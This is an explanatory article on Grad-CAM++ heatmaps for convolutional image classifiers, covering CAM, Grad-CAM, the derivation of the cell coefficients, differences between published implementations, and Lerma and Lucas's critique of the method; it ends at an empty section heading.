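# Grad-CAM++: heatmaps for inspecting convolutional image classifiers

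## Feature maps, gradients and class heatmaps

Grad-CAM++ is a method for inspecting image classifiers. It takes an image, a trained convolutional neural network and one of the network's classes, and produces a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that count towards that class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Grad-CAM++* as a refinement of Grad-CAM, which generalises the older class activation mapping (CAM). All three methods multiply the network's internal feature maps by weights and add them up, but they differ in where the weights come from. Researchers disagree about how much the refinement adds to Grad-CAM, and about whether any heatmap of this family reliably shows what a classifier used.

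### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional classifier is a series of layers that turns the pixels of an image into one number per class. Much of the early work on heatmaps used VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

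VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across their input, covering 3×3 positions at a time. At each stop, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's learned weights and adds up the products. A function called ReLU then sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a feature map, whose positions are called cells. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes to a Stanford University course, describes first-layer filters that respond to edges or blotches of colour and higher-layer filters that respond to entire honeycomb or wheel-like patterns. A large number in a cell means, roughly, that the filter's pattern occurs near that place in the image.

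Between groups of convolutional layers, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the width and height of every map. VGG-16 begins with 64 maps of 224×224 cells. After four poolings, its last convolutional layer has 512 maps of 14×14 cells, which the heatmap methods usually use. Each cell stands for a block of 16×16 pixels, but because of the earlier filters and poolings, its value depends on a window of 196×196 pixels, most of the image. A heatmap from this layer is therefore coarse, and the evidence behind a bright cell may lie outside its block.

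A fifth pooling reduces the maps to 7×7 cells. The fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then turn these 25,088 numbers into 4,096, into 4,096 again, and finally into 1,000 class scores. A class score S, also called a logit, can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

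Here c is the class in question and j runs over all classes. With three classes, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each class's probability depends on the scores of all classes, so it can fall when another class's score rises, even if the class's own score stays the same.

### Class activation mapping

Fully connected layers mix all positions together, so the class scores carry no direct trace of where in the image the evidence was. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, got round this by rebuilding the end of the network. They took out the fully connected layers and put in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of its cells, followed by a single linear layer. If A^k is feature map number k, Z is the number of cells in it, and w_k is the weight that the linear layer gives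 to map k for the chosen class, then the class score is

S = Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij

The order of the two sums does not matter, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) Σ_ij [ Σ_k w_k A^k_ij ]

The bracket holds one number for each cell (i, j), and together those numbers form the heatmap. CAM needs no approximation here. The class score is exactly the average of the heatmap, once the linear layer's constant term is set aside, as Zhou and colleagues do. (Their formula has a sum over cells where this one has a mean, which changes only the scale.)

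Zhou and colleagues had to retrain each classifier after changing its architecture for CAM, and the share of ImageNet validation images for which VGG's top answer was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. If someone uses CAM to inspect a classifier already in use, the heatmap comes from a modified copy of that classifier.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues removed that requirement in *Grad-CAM* (2016), short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. Their method leaves the network unchanged and takes the weights from gradients. The gradient g at a cell is the rate at which the class score changes as that cell's activation changes. If g is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.005. If g is negative, a small increase in activation would lower the score.

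The computation begins with a forward pass: the image goes through the network, and the program stores the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and the score of the chosen class, before softmax. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus from the score back to those maps. For VGG-16 this yields 512×14×14 gradients, one per cell. Grad-CAM averages them within each map to get the map weight:

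w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij g^k_ij

It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

heatmap = ReLU( Σ_k w_k A^k )

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because they want only evidence in favour of the class. They reason that cells with negative totals probably belong to other categories, and the heatmaps matched objects less well without this step. Interpolation then enlarges the 14×14 grid to 224×224 pixels, and normalisation rescales its values to between 0 and 1 for display.

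CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient at every cell of a map is the linear layer's weight for that map divided by Z. Averaging the gradients therefore loses no information, and normalising the heatmap removes the factor 1/Z. In VGG-16, which has fully connected layers, the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards those differences.

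A case with two feature maps of 2×2 cells shows the arithmetic. The activations and gradients below are invented.

| Cell | A^1 | g^1 | A^2 | g^2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

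The gradients of map 1 add up to 2.0, so its weight is 2.0/4 = 0.5. The gradients of map 2 add up to −0.8, so its weight is −0.8/4 = −0.2. In the top-right cell, the weighted sum is 0.5×1 − 0.2×2 = 0.1. The two bottom cells are equally dark, the left one because neither map is active there and the right one because map 2 is strongly active and counts against the class.

Normalising here means dividing by the largest value, 1.5. The last column would be the same if every gradient in the table were a thousand times smaller. The brightest cell of a normalised heatmap is always 1 (unless the whole map is zero), so the colours show how the evidence is spread over the image but not how much there is. For the same reason, viewers can't use brightness to compare the strength of two heatmaps.

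Selvaraju and colleagues took a photograph of a dog and a cat, to which VGG-16 assigned a probability of 0.4 for "boxer", and altered it imperceptibly until the network assigned "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, which puts its class score about 46 below that of "airliner", but the Grad-CAM heatmap for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They count this as robustness to tampering, but a viewer who saw only the heatmap could not have told that the network now gave "boxer" almost no probability.

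### Where the object is, and what the classifier used

People use heatmaps to find the object in an image or to learn what the classifier relied on, whether or not that was the object. The first use requires good localisation, meaning that the heatmap coincides with a box or outline drawn by a person. The second requires faithfulness. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) note in their review of the CAM family, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, that a visually sharp map can be unfaithful, and that a faithful map can expose an unwanted shortcut in the classifier.

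A heatmap can locate an object poorly and still show what the classifier relies on. In *Tell Me Where to Look*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a VGG network on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs covering 20 kinds of object, and found that its Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boat" fell on the water. To check whether the network relied on water, they collected 50 photographs of boats with no water in view and 50 of water with no boat. The network was right about 42% of the boats without water, and it wrongly reported a boat in 70% of the pictures of water alone. Its accuracy on the ordinary validation images was 83%. A hundred pictures from the internet are a small test, and the network must have learned something about boats themselves to recognise 42% of them without water. Still, the errors fit the heatmaps, which were a largely accurate account of this classifier. Heatmaps that neatly outlined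 the boats would have hidden its reliance on water.

This happens because the training labels give only the class of the whole image, which is not enough information to distinguish an object from whatever always appears beside it. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) make this point in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, using trains and tracks, and snowmobiles and snow, as examples.

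Two classifiers can reach the same answer on the same picture from different evidence. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of an image's local features. Both recognised horses accurately. Heatmaps from another technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher-vector classifier they mostly highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A heatmap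 method that always outlined the horse would have scored perfectly on localisation for both classifiers, but it would have misrepresented the evidence the Fisher-vector classifier used.

The two properties therefore need separate tests, and Selvaraju and colleagues ran both on Grad-CAM. To test localisation, they kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a box round the largest connected piece, and compared it with the human-drawn box. An answer counted as correct only if both the box and the class were right. The error on ImageNet was 56.5% for Grad-CAM with VGG-16 and 57.2% for CAM with its modified network. Grad-CAM had the slightly lower error because the unmodified VGG-16 gets the class right more often. Among images with the right class, the box was also right for about 62% with Grad-CAM and 64% with CAM.

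The faithfulness test covered patches of the image one at a time, recorded how much the network's score changed, and checked whether the heatmap ranked the patches in the same order. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 is perfect agreement. Grad-CAM scored higher, but neither method agreed closely with the effect of covering the patches.

### The faults that Grad-CAM++ set out to mend

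Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw two faults in Grad-CAM. Its heatmaps often cover only parts of an object, such as part of a snake's body or a bird without its head and legs in their illustrations. When an image contains several objects of the same class, such as a group of dogs, Grad-CAM also fails to highlight every one. They regard this second fault as serious because such photographs are very common.

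Both complaints appear to be about localisation, but whether they also concern faithfulness depends on the classifier. Zhou and colleagues' heatmaps for "hen" and "briard", a breed of dog, highlighted the animal's head. If the network used only the head, a heatmap of the whole animal would overstate the evidence. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a heatmap that agrees with human-drawn boxes may not show what drove the decision. They maintain that the missing parts also matter to the network, and they devised tests of faithfulness to support this claim. They attribute the faults to Grad-CAM's map weight, a plain average in which every cell's gradient counts equally. Grad-CAM++ replaces this average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients.

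## How Grad-CAM++ weights gradients, and why its authors expect better maps

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue against the plain average with an invented example. A network classifies images by whether an object is present, and its last convolutional layer has three feature maps of 80 cells each. A cell is 1 where the map's filter detects its pattern and 0 elsewhere. The three maps have 15, 4 and 2 active cells, and the gradient is 1 at each active cell and 0 at the rest.

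Grad-CAM adds up the gradients of each map and divides by 80, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If the footprints lie in different parts of the image, their brightness in the normalised heatmap is 1, 0.27 and 0.13, and the smallest nearly disappears. Yet all three patterns are evidence for the object, and every active cell has the same activation and the same gradient.

On this account, both faults of Grad-CAM have the same cause. If several dogs in one photograph activate different feature maps over areas of different size, the dogs with smaller areas appear fainter in the heatmap. Parts of a single animal can fade in the same way, if one map responds to a bird's body and another to its legs.

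The remedy in the example is to divide each gradient by the size of its footprint before adding them up. Each of the 15 active cells in the largest map then counts 1/15, each of the 4 in the middle map 1/4, and each of the 2 in the smallest map 1/2. All three weights are then 1, so the footprints are equally bright.

Equal brightness also matches the cells' effect on the score here, since setting any one active cell to zero would lower the score by about 1, whichever map it belongs to. Grad-CAM makes the cells look unequal only because its average includes the zero gradients outside the footprints. If the gradient were 1 at all 80 cells of every map, Grad-CAM would give each map a weight of 1 and nothing would fade. In the rebuilt networks that CAM uses, gradients are uniform across each map, so zero gradients cannot cause this fault there.

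VGG-16 is closer to the example. Its fifth pooling layer passes on only the most active cell of each 2×2 block, so the other three get a gradient of zero. At least 147 of the 196 gradients in every map are therefore zero. The match is only partial, because a block with no activity can still have a gradient.

### The general form of the map weight

Real gradients are not all 0 or 1, and Grad-CAM++ needs a rule that works for any values. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write the map weight as

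w_k = Σ_ij α^k_ij · ReLU( ∂Y/∂A^k_ij )

Y is the network's output for the chosen class, whose exact form the paper specifies later, and ∂Y/∂A^k_ij is its gradient at one cell. The factor α^k_ij is the cell coefficient. Grad-CAM uses 1/Z for every cell instead and doesn't apply a ReLU to the gradient.

Because of the ReLU, only cells with positive gradients contribute to the weight. Chattopadhyay and colleagues support this choice with earlier results suggesting that positive gradients matter most. Those results came from deconvolution and guided backpropagation, two methods that trace a network's activity back to the image's pixels. The researchers treat the idea as a hypothesis, and in their own test Grad-CAM++ did markedly worse without the ReLU.

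The Grad-CAM++ paper calls its method a generalisation of Grad-CAM because the formula becomes Grad-CAM's when every coefficient equals 1/Z. The two formulas match exactly only if the ReLU is left out or no gradient is negative. With the ReLU, coefficients of 1/Z give positive-gradient Grad-CAM, which sets negative gradients to zero before averaging.

### Deriving the cell coefficients

The derivation starts from the relation behind CAM, in which the output is a weighted sum of the pooled feature maps:

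Y = Σ_k w_k · Σ_ij A^k_ij

(The factor 1/Z is now part of the weight.) The relation is exact in CAM's networks but an assumption for VGG-16, with its fully connected layers. Putting the general form of the weight into it gives

Y = Σ_k [ Σ_ab α^k_ab · ∂Y/∂A^k_ab ] · [ Σ_ij A^k_ij ]

The indices a and b run over the same cells as i and j. Chattopadhyay and colleagues drop the ReLU here, reasoning that it only determines which gradients pass. They put it back at the end.

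Next they differentiate both sides with respect to the activation of a single cell. From here on the index k is omitted, since everything concerns one map, and T stands for the map's total activation, Σ_ab A_ab. The right-hand side is a product of two brackets, so the product rule gives two terms:

∂Y/∂A_ij = Σ_ab α_ab · ∂Y/∂A_ab + T · α_ij · ∂²Y/∂A_ij²

One term appears because raising the cell's activation raises T by the same amount, and the other because raising the activation also changes the gradient at that cell. This step treats the coefficients as constants and ignores any effect of one cell's activation on another cell's gradient.

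Differentiating once more with respect to the same cell gives

∂²Y/∂A_ij² = 2 · α_ij · ∂²Y/∂A_ij² + T · α_ij · ∂³Y/∂A_ij³

The factor 2 appears because each of the two earlier terms contributes the same second derivative. The coefficient now stands in both terms on the right, and solving for it gives

α_ij = (∂²Y/∂A_ij²) / ( 2 · ∂²Y/∂A_ij² + T · ∂³Y/∂A_ij³ )

Lerma and Lucas (2022) dispute several of these steps in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, but the resulting formula can be tested whether or not its derivation is sound.

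It remains to choose Y. The class score S itself will not do for a network like VGG-16. Between the last convolutional layer and the scores, VGG-16 has only pooling, linear layers and ReLUs, so S changes in straight-line pieces as an activation changes. Its second and third derivatives are zero, and the coefficient would be 0/0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore set Y = exp(S), since the exponential function can be differentiated any number of times. With g for the gradient of S at the cell, the derivatives are

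∂Y/∂A_ij = exp(S) · g

∂²Y/∂A_ij² = exp(S) · g²

∂³Y/∂A_ij³ = exp(S) · g³

The higher derivatives have turned into powers of the first one. The factor exp(S) cancels out of the fraction, which leaves

α_ij = g² / ( 2g² + T · g³ )

Where g is zero this is again 0/0, and implementations set the coefficient to zero. Everywhere else, as Lerma and Lucas point out, dividing above and below by g² gives the simpler form

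α_ij = 1 / ( 2 + T · g )

Grad-CAM++ therefore needs only the same backward pass as Grad-CAM, after which it squares and cubes the gradients. Computing second and third derivatives directly for all 100,352 cells in VGG-16's last convolutional layer would normally take far more work than computing the gradients. The shortcut is exact only if the layers after the chosen feature maps are linear or piecewise linear. With a curved activation function in between, the second derivative of S is no longer zero, and the formula leaves it out.

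Chattopadhyay and colleagues also work out the coefficients for Y equal to the softmax probability p_c of the chosen class c. The gradient of that probability at a cell is

∂p_c/∂A_ij = p_c · ( g_c − Σ_j p_j · g_j )

where g_j is the gradient of class j's score, and j in the sum runs over the classes. A pattern that raises every class's score equally has no effect on the probability, so its gradient is zero, whereas the exponential version would count it in favour of the class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that a single backward pass still suffices. However, the second derivative requires the gradients of all the class scores separately, and a backward pass ordinarily yields the gradient of one score. An older file in their code repository computes the softmax version in a loop over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The current program uses the exponential.

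### The three footprints under the final formula

In the example, every activation in a footprint is 1, so T is the size of the footprint. With gradients of 1, the coefficient at each active cell is 1/(2 + 15) in the largest map, 1/(2 + 4) in the middle one and 1/(2 + 2) in the smallest.

| Active cells | Grad-CAM weight | Brightness | Cell coefficient | Grad-CAM++ weight | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
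| 15 | 15/80 = 0.19 | 1 | 1/17 | 15/17 = 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 4/80 = 0.05 | 0.27 | 1/6 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2/80 = 0.025 | 0.13 | 1/4 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.57 |

A footprint of n cells gets a weight of n/(n + 2), which runs from 0.33 for a single cell to 0.98 for a map active everywhere. These weights are much closer together than Grad-CAM's, which would differ by a factor of 80 for the same two maps. The 2 in the denominator makes them unequal, whereas coefficients of one over the footprint gave equal weights.

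How much the formula evens out the weights depends on the size of T · g, which is roughly what the map would add to the class score if all of its cells had this cell's gradient. If T · g is large compared with 2, the coefficient is close to 1/(T · g), so a map that already adds a lot to the score gets correspondingly smaller coefficients. If T · g is small, every coefficient is close to 1/2 and the weights are hardly evened out. In the example, where the gradients are 1, T · g is well above 2 for the two larger maps, so the evening out is strong.

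The formula can also overcorrect. If the gradient is 1 at all 80 cells of every map, Grad-CAM gives the maps equal weights, as CAM would. The Grad-CAM++ weights are 80/17, 80/6 and 80/4 (about 4.7, 13.3 and 20), so the smallest footprint becomes the brightest. Unlike Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ therefore does not reproduce CAM's weights in the networks where those weights are exact. Smaller gradients reduce this distortion, but they also reduce the evening out of brightness between large and small footprints.

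The final formula for the coefficients poorly fits Chattopadhyay and colleagues' description of them as a measure of each cell's importance to the decision. Within one map, T is the same for every cell, so the coefficient can vary only with the gradient, and among positive gradients it is smaller where the gradient is larger. Suppose a map has a total activation of 10, and two of its cells have gradients of 0.1 and 0.4. Their coefficients are 1/3 and 1/6, so they add 0.033 and 0.067 to the map weight. The second gradient is four times the first but adds only twice as much. In effect, the coefficients reduce the influence of strong gradients and keep a map with a large total activation from dominating the heatmap.

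### The algorithm step by step

For a chosen image and class, a program computes a Grad-CAM++ heatmap as follows.

1. Run the image through the network. Store the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer and the score S of the chosen class, before softmax.
2. Run a backward pass from S to those feature maps, which gives a gradient g^k_ij for every cell.
3. Add up the activations of each feature map to get its total, T_k = Σ_ij A^k_ij.
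4. At every cell with a positive gradient, compute the cell coefficient α^k_ij = 1/(2 + T_k · g^k_ij). Set it to zero at all other cells.
5. Multiply each gradient by its coefficient and add up the products within each feature map. The result is the map weight w_k.
6. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together cell by cell, and apply ReLU.
7. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and rescale it to between 0 and 1.

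Step 4 skips the negative gradients because the ReLU in the formula would remove them. The steps also use the gradients of S where the formula uses those of exp(S). The two differ by the factor exp(S), which is the same for every cell and every map, so normalising the heatmap removes it. Lerma and Lucas consider it safer to leave the factor out, because exponentials of large scores can cause numerical problems.

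The ReLU in step 6 has no effect if the feature maps come from a layer that ends in a ReLU, as VGG-16's do. The activations and the weights from step 5 are then never negative, so their weighted sum cannot be negative either. In Grad-CAM, a feature map with a negative weight can darken cells that other maps have brightened. Grad-CAM++ has no negative weights, which by itself tends to make the highlighted area larger.

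The two 2×2 feature maps from the account of Grad-CAM can be used to check a program that computes Grad-CAM++ weights. Map 1 has a total activation of 4 and gradients of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Its weight is 0.8/5.2 + 3 × 0.4/3.6 = 0.487. Map 2 has a total activation of 6 and gradients of 0.2, −0.6, 0 and −0.4. Only the top-left cell has a positive gradient, so the weight is 0.2/3.2 = 0.063.

In the bottom-right cell only map 2 is active, and its gradient there is negative. Grad-CAM leaves the cell dark, but Grad-CAM++ gives it a brightness of 0.17, because the small positive gradient in the opposite corner makes the weight of the whole map positive.

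### Differences between published programs

The code that Chattopadhyay and colleagues published contains a step missing from their paper. After computing the coefficients, the program divides them, separately for each feature map, by their sum over the cells with positive gradients, so that they add up to 1. The map's weight is then a true weighted average of its positive gradients. In the example of the three footprints, the rescaled coefficients are 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2, and all three weights are equal, as the example requires. The formula in the paper only approaches this result.

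The extra step can change a heatmap considerably. In the 2×2 case, map 2 has only one positive gradient, so that cell's coefficient becomes 1 and the map's weight rises from 0.063 to 0.2. A map with one weakly positive cell now gets the same weight as a map with that gradient in every cell.

*Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam_plus_plus*, from the Keras visualisation library tf-keras-vis, also rescales the coefficients, but it divides them by their sum over all cells, including those with negative gradients. The formula can give these cells large or negative coefficients, because 2 + T · g may be close to zero or below it. The ReLU stops them from adding to the map weight directly, but they still change the sum, and therefore the coefficients of all the other cells.

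MONAI, a library for medical imaging, does not rescale, but its denominator differs from the paper's. The paper multiplies the map's total activation by the cube of the gradient at the cell being weighted, whereas MONAI multiplies each cell's activation by the cube of that cell's gradient and adds the products. The two agree in the three-footprint example, where every gradient inside a footprint is 1, but not in general. Fernandez, in *Source code for torchcam.methods.gradient*, builds the denominator the same way as MONAI for TorchCAM, a library for PyTorch. The accompanying documentation equates the one-over-footprint rule with the final formula, although for the largest footprint the rule gives 1/15 and the formula gives 1/17.

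For the 2×2 case, the different rules lead to these weights and normalised heatmaps, leaving out the common factor exp(S):

| Rule | Weight of map 1 | Weight of map 2 | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++, formula in the paper | 0.487 | 0.063 | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM++, authors' code | 0.475 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.56 |
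| Grad-CAM++, tf-keras-vis | 0.475 | −0.022 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++, MONAI | 0.278 | −0.013 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

By default, MONAI also inverts the scale for display, so the strongest cell gets the value 0. The example shows that the choice of program can determine whether a region is bright or dark, and that two of the programs can give a feature map a negative weight, which the paper's formula rules out for a layer like VGG-16's. A study's Grad-CAM++ results can therefore depend on which program produced them, though four cells with invented numbers can't show how often the programs differ on real photographs.

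### Same grid, different mixture

In all the versions, the program combines the cell coefficients and gradients of each feature map into a single number before it builds the heatmap. For VGG-16, this reduces 100,352 coefficients to 512 map weights. A large coefficient at one cell therefore raises the weight of the whole map, which brightens every place where the map is active rather than that cell in particular. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' term "pixel-wise weighting" is easy to misread as a weighting of places in the heatmap.

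Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ add up the same feature maps and differ only in the weights, so their heatmaps have the same grid, which is 14×14 cells for VGG-16. The documentation of the DEEL-AI software gives 7×7 for ResNet-50, a later and deeper network. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image smooths it but adds no detail. If a Grad-CAM++ heatmap shows a bird's legs where Grad-CAM's does not, some feature map was already active at the legs, and Grad-CAM gave it too little weight or cancelled it with another map. Changing the weights cannot separate two neighbouring dogs if no feature map separates them.

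Grad-CAM++ mixes the same feature maps as Grad-CAM in different proportions, which limits the ways it can improve the heatmap. In the abstract of their 2018 conference paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues promise better localisation and an explanation of several objects of one class in a single image. A different mixture can achieve both if the objects and parts that Grad-CAM misses have feature maps of their own. The formula does not establish that the new mixture is also closer to what the classifier used. For that, they rely on experiments, including masking tests that favoured Grad-CAM++.

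Guided Grad-CAM++ images show detail as fine as single hairs or feathers, but this detail comes from a second technique, guided backpropagation. This technique runs a backward pass from the class score to the pixels of the image. At each ReLU, it lets a gradient through only if the ReLU was active in the forward pass and the gradient is positive. The result is a full-resolution image, 224×224 pixels for VGG-16, that mostly resembles a drawing of edges and textures. Guided Grad-CAM++ multiplies this image, pixel by pixel, by the enlarged Grad-CAM++ heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues had already combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation in the same way.

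In such a picture, the heatmap only selects the regions where the fine lines remain visible. The authors' code caps the heatmap at a quarter of its maximum before multiplying. All regions above that level therefore count equally, and the picture no longer shows which of them had the most weight.

The method also works on networks that do tasks other than labelling photographs, as long as they contain convolutional layers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied it to a network that writes image captions and to one that recognises actions in video. In the video network, each feature map also extends over time, so the sums run over frames as well as positions.

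## The view that Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with positive gradients

Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's map weight by multiplying each gradient by a cell coefficient and setting negative gradients to zero. Lerma and Lucas accept that Grad-CAM++ usually does better than Grad-CAM in published comparisons, but attribute most of the improvement to removing negative gradients. That change takes one extra operation in a program and needs no derivation.

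To separate the two changes, they compare Grad-CAM++ with positive-gradient Grad-CAM, which they call Grad-CAM+. Its map weight is

w_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ReLU( g^k_ij )

Lerma and Lucas found this rule in some existing programs, which called it simply "Grad-CAM". Anyone who uses such a program as the baseline is comparing Grad-CAM++ with a method that already discards negative gradients. If Lerma and Lucas are right, the comparison will show almost no difference.

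### Objections to the derivation

The derivation of the cell coefficients starts from one equation, which requires the weighted sum of the maps' total activations to equal the network's output Y. For a given image and class, the only unknowns are the coefficients, and VGG-16 has 100,352 of them in its last convolutional layer. Lerma and Lucas write out the full set of solutions and show that almost any choice of numbers for the cells works once they are all multiplied by the common factor that makes the weighted sum equal Y.

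One permitted choice is to weight every cell equally. The map weights are then the same as Grad-CAM's, apart from a common factor that normalisation removes. If the ReLU stays in the equation, equal weighting gives Grad-CAM with positive gradients. Grad-CAM therefore satisfies the requirement behind Grad-CAM++, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer another solution.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues get a single answer by differentiating the equation with the coefficients held constant. But a coefficient that solves the equation for one set of activations generally has to change when the activations change. Lerma and Lucas compare the step to solving αx = x² for α. At x = 3, the solution is α = 3. Differentiating both sides with α held constant gives α = 2x, which is 6 at x = 3 and does not satisfy the original equation. The correct derivative has an extra term for the rate at which α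 changes, and since that rate is also unknown, differentiating does not help find α.

The derivation would still be wrong if the coefficients were constant, because it leaves out cross-derivatives. Raising the activation of one cell also changes the gradient of Y at other cells, in the same feature map and in all the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep only the change at the cell itself. With Y = exp(S) and a network like VGG-16, the second derivative they keep is exp(S)·g², and the one they drop for a pair of cells with gradients g and h is exp(S)·g·h. The dropped terms are of the same order of magnitude as the one they keep, and each cell can have about 25,000 of them.

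Putting these terms back does not rescue the formula. Lerma and Lucas give the corrected equation in general form. For Y = exp(S) in a piecewise linear network it reduces to

g^k_ij = W_k + g^k_ij · Σ_l T_l W_l

where W_k is the sum of α·g over the cells of map k, and l runs over all the maps. The starting equation, divided by exp(S), requires Σ_l T_l W_l = 1. Substituting this leaves W_k = 0 for every map, so the sum that had to be 1 is 0. No constant coefficients can satisfy the requirement over even a small range of activations.

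Lerma and Lucas also point out that the formula contains only second and third derivatives of Y. Adding 5 to Y changes none of its derivatives, so the formula gives the same coefficients and the weighted sum in the starting equation stays the same. That sum should now be 5 larger, so the same coefficients cannot satisfy the equation both before and after the change.

The choice of exp(S) is arbitrary as well. Chattopadhyay and colleagues need an increasing function of the class score that they can differentiate several times, and exp(λS) meets that condition for any positive λ. It leads to a different coefficient:

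α_ij = 1 / ( 2 + λ · T · g )

If λ is close to zero, every coefficient is close to 1/2, which gives positive-gradient Grad-CAM. If λ is very large, a cell with a positive gradient adds about g/(λ·T·g) = 1/(λ·T) to the map weight, so the size of its gradient no longer matters. Grad-CAM++ has λ = 1, which puts it somewhere between these extremes.

Changing λ has the same effect on the coefficients as multiplying all the class scores by λ. Doubling all of a network's class scores would not change how it ranks the classes or its normalised Grad-CAM heatmaps, but it could change its Grad-CAM++ heatmaps.

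A rule with a faulty derivation can still work well in practice. Lerma and Lucas think weighting individual cells may be worth keeping, with a formula that is numerically stable and properly justified. Yamauchi (2024), in *Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++*, also finds fault with the plain average, in a heatmap method for object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. That method averages gradients and may highlight only part of the important regions, so Yamauchi replaces the average with a weighted combination.

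### Coefficients close to one half

The size of T · g determines how much the coefficients, 1/(2 + T · g), even out the map weights. Lerma and Lucas measured both T · g and the coefficients in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For one sample image, most values of T · g lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. All the other images they tried gave similar results. They then ran the network on 10,000 photographs from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers, and the coefficients again clustered around 1/2.

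Small values are unsurprising in a layer with so many feature maps. If 512 maps contributed equally to a class score of 20, each would contribute about 0.04. Real contributions are uneven and some are negative, but T · g would reach 2 only if a single map supplied a large part of the score.

With every coefficient at 1/2, the Grad-CAM++ weight becomes

w_k ≈ ½ Σ_ij ReLU( g^k_ij )

This is the weight of positive-gradient Grad-CAM multiplied by Z/2, a factor that normalisation removes. The approximation is a little better than the measured range suggests. VGG-16's activations are never negative after the ReLU, so coefficients above 1/2 occur only at cells with negative gradients, which do not contribute to the weight. If T · g were at most 0.15 everywhere, the contributing coefficients would lie between 0.465 and 0.5, and the ratio between any two map weights would differ from its value in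 positive-gradient Grad-CAM by at most 7.5%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' example of the three footprints used gradients of 1. With gradients of 0.01, the example behaves differently. T · g is then 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02, in line with the measurements from VGG-16. The table shows how the footprints' brightness depends on the gradient.

| Method | Gradient at active cells | 15 cells | 4 cells | 2 cells | Ratio of weights |
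|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.1 : 1.0 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 1.8 : 1.3 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 4.7 : 1.8 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.01 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 7.0 : 2.0 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM | any | 1 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 7.5 : 2 : 1 |

With gradients of 0.01, the smallest footprint is almost as faint as in Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM++ no longer equalises the footprints as claimed. The ReLU makes no difference here because the example contains no negative gradients. Any improvement Grad-CAM++ makes on real photographs with gradients of this size must therefore come from something other than the effect the example describes.

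The measurements are limited as evidence about heatmaps because the plotted ranges leave out outliers and count every cell equally. Among cells with positive gradients, the outliers would be strong gradients in very active maps, which contribute most to the heatmap. At T · g = 2, for instance, the coefficient is 1/4, half the usual value. Most coefficients could therefore be close to 1/2 while a few influential ones changed the heatmap. Lerma and Lucas show one photograph for which the two methods produce nearly identical heatmaps, and their larger comparison uses the network's response to masked images.

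### The comparison on 4,219 photographs

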